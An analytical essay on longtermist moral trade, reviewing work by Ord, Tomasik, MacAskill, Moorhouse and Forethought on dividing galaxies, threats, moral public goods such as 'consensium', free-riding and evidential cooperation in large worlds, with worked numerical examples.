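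It isn't obvious what would happen without a deal to divide the galaxies. Suppose utilitarians have 1% of all power and a majority with a different moral view has the rest. The two groups might fight until one controlled everything, or each might receive a share of every galaxy in proportion to its power. The table shows how much of the possible value each group should expect, if value on the majority's view levels off within a single galaxy.

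| | Majority | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| A fight in which the winner takes everything | 99% | 1% |
| Proportional shares of every galaxy | Almost 100% | 1% |
| The majority keeps the Milky Way | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Both groups gain from the deal if the alternative is a fight, though the utilitarians gain far more. But if the alternative is proportional shares, the majority gains almost nothing and has little reason to agree. Ord proposes side payments to solve lopsided bargains. The utilitarians could offer most of what they own on Earth, which is worth very little to them compared with 20 billion galaxies.

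*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) assumes that the alternative to compromise is a fight. In its example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the expected value of fighting is 50 for each. They could instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that this would be worth about 60 to each side. He accepts that the terms of such deals depend on each side's chance of winning, so the powerful get more of what they want, and he sees no way to avoid this.

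Some people would rather fight than compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that a happy brain's value increases with the square of its size. If all the matter in reach would make a brain worth *M*², an even chance of getting it all is worth *M*²/2, while half of the matter for certain is worth only *M*²/4, so this person would refuse to split the universe equally. But they should still accept the division that leaves only the Milky Way to others, because they would give up just one part in 10 billion.

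### Place, time and risk

The proposal works because the two groups have different preferences about place. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill gives an example in which the groups give up even less. Environmentalists keep the Earth to preserve its ecosystems, and utilitarians spread joy in distant galaxies. Groups might also want different natural resources. Some may need habitable rocky planets, while others would accept any source of energy.

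Groups can also gain from trade when they differ in patience. Suppose two groups each own 100 units of resources now and 100 that become available in a million years. The patient group values all units equally, and the impatient group values a later unit at a tenth of a present one. If the patient group trades 50 of its present units for 80 of the other group's later units, the total value of its holdings rises from 200 to 230 by its own valuation, and the impatient group's rises from 110 to 152 by its own.

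Trade can also exploit different attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a cautious group owns three galaxies, each with a 50% chance of being empty, and would exchange them for one that is certainly empty. A group with a linear view should accept the trade, since it gives up one empty galaxy and gets an expected one and a half in return.

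Most of this bargaining would probably happen before anyone reached the galaxies, so the groups would be trading claims to them. Tomasik also thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first probes leave. Once the probes had spread, delegates from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and news of the result would take as long to return. An alternative is to give every probe the same compromise goals, so that no group can cheat by settling more than its share. Either way, the probes' descendants would have to stick to the agreed goals for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very hard to ensure.

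Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, and even Paul may not know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligent AI will make unbreakable contracts possible and good deals very easy to find. Such a contract would hold Paul to his promise, but Victoria still wouldn't know what he would have done without it. Similarly, a majority that never intended to settle the distant galaxies might pretend to want them so that it could charge the utilitarians for staying away.

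### Hybrid goods and linear views

Two groups that want to use the same matter differently may still find a use that serves both. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. For example, if hedonists care only about bliss and a group of list theorists cares mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

If both groups have linear views and each owns half of the galaxies, each gets 50% of the possible value by working alone. If they instead build a hybrid society that is 90% as good on each view as the best use of resources, each gets 90%. No hybrid can be worth more than 100%, so it can at most double what each group gets alone. When the shares are unequal, the larger group has less to gain. A group that owns 99% of the galaxies should refuse any hybrid less than 99% as good as its own ideal.

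Most hybrids between linear views probably wouldn't be good enough. Suppose a mind needs one unit of hardware for bliss and another for wisdom. If the groups fill every galaxy with minds that have both, each gets 50% of the possible value, the same as if it had used half the galaxies for its own goal. The hybrid helps only if some of the hardware can serve both purposes. If half a unit can, the combined mind needs 1.5 units instead of two, and each group gets 67%. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little overlap, because they think the best use of resources is very specific on each view, and the vast majority of other uses are less than half as good.

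Two such groups also have less to gain from trading on differences in place, time and risk. If both value every galaxy equally, don't discount the future and care only about expected value, neither will give up more for a galaxy that is nearby, available soon or certain to be empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with similar values can have less to offer each other than people who care about different things. For example, Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different deities, and nobody can worship both at once. Either would find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Two utilitarians who disagree about whether to build blissful mouse brains or vast minds are in the same position as Annie and Bob.

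If the right view is linear, a good outcome therefore depends mostly on how much its supporters own before they trade with other linear groups. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences will be altruists. They reason that few people today care about anything on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But this may change if people who have satisfied their ordinary wants turn to selfish ones that have no limit, such as collecting galaxies.

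Suppose one person in 1,000 is an altruist, all altruists have linear preferences, and everyone is equally wealthy. The guess then implies that a tenth of all people have linear preferences. If everyone else sells their distant galaxies to this tenth, the altruists' share rises from 0.1% to about 1%. But a mostly-great future requires at least 50%, so one person in 20 would have to be an altruist, and all altruists would need to hold the right view. Groups with linear preferences might do better if they pooled their money for something they all value, but ordinary trade between them seems unlikely to be enough.

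### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that groups will make threats instead of offers. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives her the resources, she uses them for things he doesn't value. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

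Binding commitments make both promises and threats believable, so the technology that would make moral trade easier could also make extortion easier. People with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

How much damage threats would do depends on how heavily bad things count against good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, in the worst way possible, and the remaining 99% are put to the best use. If good and bad weigh equally, the future is worth

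0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98,

a loss of two percentage points. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, it is worth

0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01,

which is worse than extinction. The table gives their view of how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future on various moral views. It distinguishes, as before, between counting good and bad things jointly and counting them separately.

| Moral view | If some threats are carried out | If threats are prevented |
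|---|---|---|
| Bounded, counted jointly, bad weighs about as much as good | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, counted jointly, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bad weighs about as much as good | Unlikely without hybrid goods | Unlikely without hybrid goods |
| Linear, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without hybrid goods |

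The table may be too optimistic about separate counting. On the version considered earlier, one bad star among 10²² destroys half of the value of the universe, and ordinary cruelty could produce one even if nobody made any threats. But preventing threats does seem likely to help a great deal on most of the other views. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since that could be enough to achieve a near-best future on many of them.

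It may be hard to outlaw threats without also outlawing ordinary bargaining. Most legal systems forbid demanding money with threats of violence, but Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that anyone can draw the line objectively, and they aren't sure that all groups would accept a law against threats or that it would last. They admit that they haven't studied the problem in depth. There is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

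### Bans and the timing of a bargain

A majority could also prevent trade by banning whatever a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't value these drugs highly, but a minority does, and a hedonist might regard them as among the best things money can buy. A majority that found hedonium disgusting could ban it everywhere and lose almost nothing by doing so. If the best legal alternative produced a thousandth as much pleasure as hedonium, filling all 20 billion galaxies with it would be worth no more to a hedonistic utilitarian than 20 million galaxies of hedonium.

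The galaxy-sharing proposal assumes that the majority doesn't much mind what happens in distant galaxies. That may be wrong, since some environmentalists would regard widespread settlement of space as a catastrophe. Paying them to accept it might not work. Tomasik notes that when people hold something sacred, an offer of money can make them less willing to compromise, although they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. Environmentalists who would be insulted by an offer of wealth might therefore accept space settlement in exchange for permanent protection of the Earth's ecosystems.

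Trade also becomes less promising if power is concentrated, because when only a few people have anything to bargain with, it is less likely that any of them holds the right view. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if people bargained now, many of them could get most of what they want from a modest amount of resources. Once they had become extremely rich, their remaining wants might be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they may be more willing now to agree on a procedure that doesn't favour any particular view.

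### MacAskill's revised estimate

In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%, and he settled on 5% to 10% after analysing them in more depth. This is his best guess, not the output of a model. Because it is an expected value, a typical future need not achieve 5% to 10% of the possible value. A 7% chance of a near-best future, with almost worthless futures otherwise, would give a similar figure.

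The revision makes little difference to whether altruists should prioritize survival or the quality of the future. In the earlier comparison, where a surviving future was worth 0.1, making it as good as possible added 36 times as much expected value as removing all risk to survival. At 0.05 the ratio is 76, and at 0.01 it is 396.

In his summary, MacAskill calls it a big caveat that the estimate leaves out s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. If there were a 1% chance of a future ten times as bad as the best feasible future is good, that alone would subtract 0.1 from the expected value and cancel even the top of his range.

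## A million galaxy owners and a good they all value

Groups with linear preferences gain little from swapping galaxies, but they might gain far more by pooling resources to produce something they all value a little. Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (Forethought, 2026) that this kind of moral trade could lead even quite selfish people to put most of their resources into a shared good.

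In this thought experiment, a society has a million people, each of whom owns a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulations of themselves or with consensium, a stand-in for whatever best satisfies the values everyone shares. The name is a play on "hedonium", and consensium might turn out to be hedonium or civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Every owner values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. Both preferences are linear in quantity.

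Let a galaxy of one's own simulations be worth 1, so that a galaxy of consensium is worth 0.001. Owners who act alone will all choose simulations, and each gets 1. If they all fund consensium instead, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, although they have all given up the thing they like best. The deal is worth making as long as more than 1,000 owners take part. Two equal groups can at most double their value by using a hybrid good.

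The deal works even if some owners are more altruistic than others. Someone who values consensium a tenth as much as simulations gains more from it than someone who values consensium a thousandth as much, but both should agree to spend everything on consensium. Forethought therefore suggests that how strongly people hold their shared values may matter less than what those values are.

Consensium is a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not without that assurance. Most public goods, such as parks, also benefit the people who pay for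 them. Distant galaxies are a purer case of a moral public good because their owners will never visit them.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Real people also need food and shelter, so the article adds them to a fuller model. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what the person spends on basics, including luxuries for their biological self, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium. There are ten billion people and $100 trillion, and a unit of anything costs $1.

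Because of the square root, basics matter a great deal at first and then less and less. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), while an extra dollar of simulations always adds 0.025. These are equal when *x* is 400, so someone acting alone buys $400 of basics and spends the rest on simulations. They spend nothing on consensium, because a dollar of it adds only a five-billionth as much as a dollar of simulations. This is true both of a single ruler who owns the whole $100 trillion and of each of ten billion people with $10,000.

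Now suppose that the ten billion people can coordinate, so that whenever one of them gives a dollar to consensium, all the others do too. Each dollar given then adds

10,000,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05,

which is twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Nobody buys simulations any more. People also stop buying basics sooner, at $100, where 1/(2√*x*) equals 0.05, and give the remaining $9,900 to consensium.

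| | Basics | Simulations | Consensium | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion, for the ruler |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 each |
| Ten billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 each |

The last column, which follows from the formula, shows that coordination makes people only about twice as well off here, not a thousand times, because consensium becomes worth funding once five billion people take part, and ten billion is only twice that. If the same $100 trillion belonged to 4.9 billion people, they would spend nothing on consensium even with perfect coordination, but 5.1 billion people would spend about $98 trillion on it. The column also shows that a ruler who already owned everything would have no selfish reason to share it.

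The numbers are only illustrative. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value their own projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as a shared good, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions. The number of people who must share power for consensium to get any funding depends directly on that ratio.

### Why a good deal might still fail

Every galaxy owner would like the others to fund consensium while they keep their own simulations. If 999,999 owners fund it and one doesn't, the free-rider gets

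999,999 × 0.001 + 1 = 1,000.999,

compared with 1,000 for joining in. Free-riding gains an owner 0.999 whatever the others do, but if they all do it, each ends up with 1. Nor can the others punish a free-rider by withholding the benefit. A harbour could once recover some of the cost of a lighthouse by charging the ships that docked there, but consensium satisfies everyone who wanted it to exist, including those who never paid.

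Friedman observed that social pressure can work in small communities. Forethought doubts that it can hold together groups much larger than a few thousand people, and points out that social norms often serve fairly arbitrary goals.

An assurance contract looks more promising. Each owner agrees to pay only if enough others sign, so nobody risks paying for a project that never happens. If the contract requires everyone to sign, free-riding is impossible, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But then one owner who is irrational, or whose values the designer has misjudged, can block the project. If each of the million owners independently has a 99.99% chance of signing, the chance that they all sign is less than one in 10⁴³.

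A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can take effect even if some refuse, but it brings back the temptation to free-ride. Forethought models 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on consensium as much as one cent spent on their own simulations. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, and everyone gets consensium worth $9 to them. But a person's signature decides the outcome only if exactly 899 others sign. If more do, that person has paid $1 for nothing. When everyone is equally likely to sign, the only stable probability of signing above zero is about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds about a third of the time.

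Larger groups do better if each person values consensium as much as before, because the gains grow with the number of people. With 100 million people who value it 0.1% as much as simulations, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, the same equation gives a success rate of about 0.1%, even though everyone would get something worth $900 to them for $1. The article gives the success rate in this case as 0.001%, which seems to be a mistake.

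These results assume that everybody signs with the same probability. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) explain that there are also efficient equilibria with voluntary participation when a public good is all-or-nothing. A designer could name 900 of the 1,000 people and ask only them to sign. Each would have a good reason to join, knowing that the deal depended on them. But this is the unanimous contract with fewer members, and it is almost as brittle. Nishimura and Shinohara also cite the economists Saijo and Yamato, who showed that full participation isn't an equilibrium when people can produce any amount of the good, as they presumably could with consensium.

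Some contracts also promise signers a small payment if the deal fails. This does little to prevent free-riding, because free-riders hope the deal will succeed without them, and signers are paid only if it doesn't. In quadratic funding, an outside source matches people's donations, but without taxes it is unclear who would provide the matching funds.

Advanced technology might make matters worse. An owner who expects a deal could alter their own mind to stop caring about consensium. The designer would then leave them out, and they would keep their simulations while the others produced the good they used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to make a deal with. The designer could commit in advance to including anyone who ever valued consensium, if this could be checked, but owners would then have a reason to alter themselves before the designer committed. Forethought has looked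 less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who contributed earlier, and accepts that one of them might work.

### Taxes and the number of governments

Because voluntary schemes look fragile, Forethought turns to taxation. The million galaxy owners should all vote for a tax that takes every galaxy, and the ten billion people in the fuller model should all vote for one that takes 99% of their money. Nobody can free-ride by voting against such a tax, because those who vote against it have to pay it too.

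But a government also taxes people who don't value what it funds. Suppose 400,000 of the galaxy owners care only about their own simulations. The other 600,000 could vote to take all the galaxies, which would make the majority a thousand times better off and leave the minority with nothing it values. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor would prefer a way for any group to fund what its members jointly value without forcing anyone else to contribute, but they don't know of one that works.

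A world of many small states would bring back the free-rider problem. If ten governments each rule 100,000 galaxy owners, each government can produce consensium worth 100 to every one of its citizens by taxing only them, so it has reason to do so whatever the others do. But if 10,000 governments each rule 100 owners, the same tax produces consensium worth only 0.1 to each citizen, who would rather keep simulations worth 1. Each government would then wait for the others to tax their citizens. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely among people while keeping the number of governments small.

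Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a follow-up from April 2026, is about how widely to spread it. If people value a shared good *m* times as much as their own projects, at least 1/*m* people must take part before a deal is worth making. The paper's guess is that *m* lies between one in a million and 1, with each power of ten equally likely. On that guess, 1,000 people have a 50% chance of being enough, 10,000 have a 67% chance, and a million are certain to be enough. Values of *m* below one in a million seem less likely, partly because such a weak preference is hard to distinguish from no preference.

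The follow-up also estimates how much sharing power among more people raises the chance that at least one of them wants to use distant galaxies well. It calls such people "bodhisattvas". Suppose they make up one person in 10,000, equally many "rivals" want the same galaxies for something incompatible, and everyone else is happy with resources closer to home. If the two groups divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers, the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 9% when 1,000 people share power, 43% when 10,000 do, and 50% when 100,000 do. Adding more people beyond that hardly changes the share.

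The main danger is that a larger group is more likely to include someone willing and able to destroy everything. If one person in a million could and would do this, a group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of a million has a 63% chance. The follow-up calls it unlikely that one person could do so much damage. After weighing the effects, it puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million, but suggests that the true figure is higher because the models leave out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

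All these figures assume that the people in power differ as much as randomly chosen humans do. Members of a small group that seized power together would probably have more similar backgrounds and values, so a clique of 1,000 might be no more diverse than a much smaller random group.

### When sharing power doesn't help

The case for wide distribution depends on linear preferences. If people get diminishing returns from their own projects, a single ruler may spend more on consensium than many people who can't coordinate, because one person's wants are easier to satisfy than a hundred people's. Sometimes the ruler also spends more than people who can coordinate. The table compares a ruler with 100 people who share the same total resources equally. Its numbers are invented, but most of the formulas come from Forethought's appendix.

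| Preferences | One ruler | 100 people, no coordination | 100 people, with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* + 0.02*g* | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diminishing: √*x* + 0.1√*g* | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Capped: *x* up to a limit of 1, plus 0.005*g* | 99% | 33% | 33% |
| A fixed 2% to shared goods | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Here *x* is spending on one's own projects, and each entry is the share of all resources that goes to consensium. The third row assumes 150 units of resources. The ruler needs one unit to satisfy every selfish want and gives the other 149 to consensium. A hundred people need 100 units, which leaves 50 for consensium. Coordination makes no difference in this row because it raises the value of a unit given to consensium only to 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, while the one unit each person needs for selfish wants is worth 1. If people cared ten times as much about consensium, coordination would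 lead them to spend everything on it.

Coordination doesn't reduce spending on shared goods in any of the cases Forethought checked, but spreading power sometimes does. This is a weak argument for dictatorship, because the model assumes that the ruler values consensium as everyone else does. A real ruler might not value it at all, or might have unlimited selfish wants.

The last row is more troubling, because it resembles how people behave now. When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. Someone like this would spend 2% of a galaxy on consensium whether or not a million others matched the gift, so coordination would achieve nothing. Forethought explains that a person would act this way if the selfish and moral parts of their mind bargained over the budget and both had the same kind of preferences.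 If the selfish part's wants levelled off as it got more while the moral part's stayed linear, the share going to shared goods would grow as the person became richer.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor still think linear preferences are plausible, partly because very rich people will soon have satisfied their other wants. There is also a theoretical argument that, given some standard technical assumptions, only views that are linear in the number of people make the value of doing good here independent of how much good already exists in distant galaxies. This is a reason to think that people ought to value shared goods linearly, or might come to after reflection, but it is much weaker evidence that they will stop donating a fixed share.

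### Whether consensium would be hedonium

Even if people do coordinate, the model doesn't say what they will fund. A hedonist can hope for hedonium only if a large enough group places some value on it, and even then the members of that group may prefer to fund something else. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of ten billion people, one billion of whom care about the glory of the same nation. The nationalist values a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If they coordinate with their fellow nationalists, each unit they give is worth

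1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 million,

but if they coordinate with everyone on consensium, it is worth only

10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1 million.

The nationalist should therefore join the smaller group. A good that everyone values competes with goods that fewer people value, but value more strongly, such as societies that share their culture or ideology.

Forethought's follow-up suggests that adding more people can lead them to abandon hedonium for national glory, but its example doesn't work. Ten people from ten nations value national glory 0.8 times as much as copies of themselves, and hedonium 0.11 times as much. They choose hedonium because, with ten people contributing, it is worth 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 to each of them, compared with 1 for copies. Ten more people then join, one from each nation, and supposedly everyone now prefers to work with their compatriot. But glory is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6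 to each of them, and hedonium is worth 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. If every nation grows by the same proportion, both figures do too, so hedonium stays ahead. Glory could win if the same people belonged to fewer, larger nations. With five nations of four people each, glory would be worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to each person, and hedonium would still be worth 2.2.

The owners might also all agree on something a hedonist considers worthless. Suppose a galaxy of people's happy simulations contains 1% as much pleasure as a galaxy of hedonium. If the million owners don't coordinate, they produce as much pleasure as 10,000 galaxies of hedonium. If they coordinate on hedonium, they produce a hundred times as much. But if they share a wish to leave space untouched, coordination reduces the pleasure to nothing, and a hedonist should prefer that they stay selfish.

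A shared good could even be harmful. Forethought mentions sadism and the excessive punishment of wrongdoers as things people might conceivably agree on. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That is a fair reason to expect few harmful shared goods, but people who have nothing against pleasure can still agree on something that is worthless to a hedonist.

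If there are objective moral facts, many people might give at least a little weight to whatever use of resources is in fact best. That use would then be a strong candidate for consensium, and if hedonism is true, it would be hedonium. But a group of only humans might care especially about minds like their own, and so fill the galaxies with happy human societies even if stranger minds could feel far more joy with the same resources. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think this bias would be less serious if the coalition also included aliens with very different biology and history. People on Earth could cooperate with most of these aliens only acausally.

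## Cooperating with similar agents who can never be contacted

In the model from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), someone who rules the whole Earth buys simulations of themselves instead of consensium, because nobody else is left to share the cost. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might change the ruler's mind. ECL is the idea that our choice is evidence of what similar agents choose in parts of the universe we can never reach, so we should choose what we would like all of them to choose.

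### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose you and a near-copy of you sit in separate rooms. The copy differs from you only in small ways, such as having forgotten a childhood memory. Each of you can either take $5 or have $10 sent to the other. You can't communicate, you will never play again, and each of you cares only about your own money. The table shows what you receive.

| | The copy gives | The copy takes |
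|---|---|---|
| You give | $10 | $0 |
| You take | $15 | $5 |

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. Your choice doesn't affect the copy's, and you end up $5 richer if you take the money, whatever the copy does, so the theory recommends taking it. If you and the copy both reason like this, you get $5 each. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that you choose it. If you give, the copy almost certainly gives too, because it thinks as you do. The realistic outcomes are $10 each or $5 each, so this theory recommends giving.

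The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If there is an 80% chance that it chooses as you do, giving is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 on average, and taking is worth (0.2 × $15) + (0.8 × $5) = $7. At 70% the two values swap, and you should take the money. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives the general rule. Giving is better if

benefit to the other > cost to you / (P(other gives, if you give) − P(other gives, if you take)).

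From here on, a correlation of 1% means that the difference between those two probabilities is one percentage point.

With more players, weaker correlations are enough to justify cooperating. Oesterheld adapts a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983, in which each of 20 people can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or add $5 to their own. If all of them cooperate, each gets $38, and if none do, each gets $5. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the correlation with each of the 19 others is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a million others, the threshold is 0.00025%.

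When Hofstadter ran a similar game with his friends, 14 defected and six cooperated. One of the six had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in a magazine as a defector. Oesterheld concludes that most people don't have strong evidential intuitions, although some experiments suggest otherwise. In one set of prisoner's dilemmas, 3% of players cooperated after learning that the other player had defected, and 16% after learning that the other had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other's choice. We would expect this from people who treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, because they no longer need that evidence once they know what the other player did. The standard explanation, however, is that the players were irrational.

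### Whether evidence is a reason to act

Many philosophers side with the causal theory. Philosophers usually debate it using Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box that contains $1 million only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes, as the causal theory recommends, and 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

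The evidential theory seems to lead to bad medical decisions, which is one reason to distrust it. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a gene makes people want to chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum offers some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. You should obviously chew, but the evidential theory appears to recommend against it because chewing is evidence that you have the gene.

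Oesterheld replies first that the gene presumably works by causing a craving, so someone who has noticed the craving gets no further evidence about whether they have the gene from what they decide after reading the study. His second reply is that you and your near-copy choose alike because you go through the same reasoning, whereas the gene influences the choice from outside that reasoning. Some decision theories count only correlations that come from shared reasoning, so they recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with the copy. ECL therefore doesn't depend on evidential decision theory in particular, despite its name.

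No experiment could settle the dispute. If you cooperate with your copy and collect $10, a causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you threw away $5.

Causal theorists sometimes have a reason to commit to cooperating. Suppose you learn that someone will copy you tonight and make you play against the copies tomorrow. If you can commit today to cooperating, you cause every copy to cooperate, and you benefit. This reason doesn't extend to distant aliens, since they won't be copied from you. But on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches that contain near-copies of everyone. A causal theorist who believes this could commit now to cooperating with their successors in the other branches. Oesterheld regards this as a weaker version of the same argument.

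### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld claims that agents scattered across a very large universe are already playing something like the donation game. They can't influence each other, and they have different goals, but some decide in similar ways and can serve each other's goals while giving up little. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world that has almost none left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a society of happy people who make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Far away, an art lover lives in a fascinating world full of misery, which she could relieve without losing much that she cares about. If each ignores the other's values, both miss a large benefit. If they think alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence that the second will be generous too.

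Such cooperation works only if the agents care about the state of the world, including regions they will never see. They must also be able to find out what the others value and have some ability to provide it, and everyone must gain from the exchange. The ruler's favourite good doesn't meet these conditions, because distant agents don't know whom to simulate. Consensium meets them if the ruler values it wherever it exists, but a ruler who wants flourishing civilisations only within reach of Earth gains nothing from those that aliens build elsewhere.

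Oesterheld thinks each participant should adopt the same compromise goal, a weighted sum of what all participants want. This may be hard to act on when their circumstances differ. In one of his examples, three players own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and have different tastes. Infinitely many ways of sharing the cake would make all three better off, so a player who sends someone a slice can't tell how large a slice to expect in return.

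Forethought's case is easier because every agent faces the same choice. Suppose each of a million agents values a dollar spent on simulations of itself at 1 and a dollar spent on consensium at 0.001. If the compromise goal weights all agents equally, a dollar spent on consensium adds 1,000 to it, while a dollar spent simulating any one agent adds only 1. Consensium is therefore also the better choice under the compromise goal.

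### How much consensium a dollar buys

To find out whether the ruler gains from cooperating, Forethought compares what happens elsewhere when the ruler spends a dollar in each of two ways. A dollar spent on simulations is evidence that similar agents also buy simulations of themselves, but the ruler only cares about those that exact copies of the ruler make. A dollar spent on consensium is evidence that similar agents buy consensium, and the ruler values all of it. The multiplier is therefore

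(correlated agents who share the ruler's consensus values) / (correlated agents who share the ruler's idiosyncratic values),

where each agent should count in proportion to the strength of the correlation.

Suppose that a million other agents share the ruler's consensus values, that each has a correlation of 1% with the ruler, and that the ruler has no exact copies. The ruler counts as one fully correlated agent, so the multiplier is

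(1 + 1,000,000 × 0.01) / 1 = 10,001.

If the ruler prefers simulations to consensium by a factor of 1,000, a dollar spent on consensium is worth about 10 times as much as one spent on simulations. If both preferences are linear, the ruler should spend everything beyond basics on consensium, and a little less than before on basics. The next table varies the assumptions. Its last column gives the value of a dollar spent on consensium relative to one spent on simulations.

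| Other agents | Correlation | Exact copies, including the ruler | Multiplier | Value of consensium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 1 | 10,001 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.05% | 1 | 501 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 1% | 100 | 101 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1% | 100 | 10,001 | 10 |

The universe in the last row is a hundred times as large as the one in the first row, but the multiplier is the same. A larger universe contains more partners but also more exact copies of the ruler, so size alone doesn't make the deal better. The multiplier depends on how many different agents reason like the ruler for each exact copy. But if the ruler cares only about their own consumption, the multiplier keeps growing with the universe, because they get nothing from what even an exact copy consumes.

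The ruler in Forethought's fuller model is harder to persuade, because they value a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. At a correlation of 1%, consensium would be worth buying only if there were at least 500 billion other agents.

Forethought thinks the multiplier could be far larger than any of these, with more than $10³⁰ of consensium for each dollar the ruler gives up. At a correlation of 1%, this would take about 10³² correlated agents for every exact copy. Forethought points out that the number of possible human genomes is astronomical, that people with the same genome can lead different lives, and that aliens and other kinds of minds could take part too. Genetic variation alone seems to allow for enough different people. If human genomes varied at only 107 places, with two options at each, there would be 1.6 × 10³² possible genomes, and real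 ones vary at millions of places.

But this figure only counts possible people, and it assumes that the universe is large enough to contain so many of them, that their choices are at least slightly correlated with the ruler's, and that they want the same consensium but different private goods. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how closely people's private values are tied to the way they make decisions, and so about how large the multiplier is.

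### Why the ruler can't free-ride

According to Forethought, ECL removes the incentive to free-ride that the million galaxy owners faced, because a ruler who buys simulations should expect everyone correlated with them to do the same. This is strictly true only if the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 1%, most of the million distant agents do what they would have done anyway, and the ruler's choice changes the expected number who cooperate by 10,000. The ruler still has no reason to free-ride, because the cooperation of those 10,000 is worth more to them than the simulations. With a multiplier below 1,000, the ruler would keep the simulations and enjoy whatever consensium the others made.

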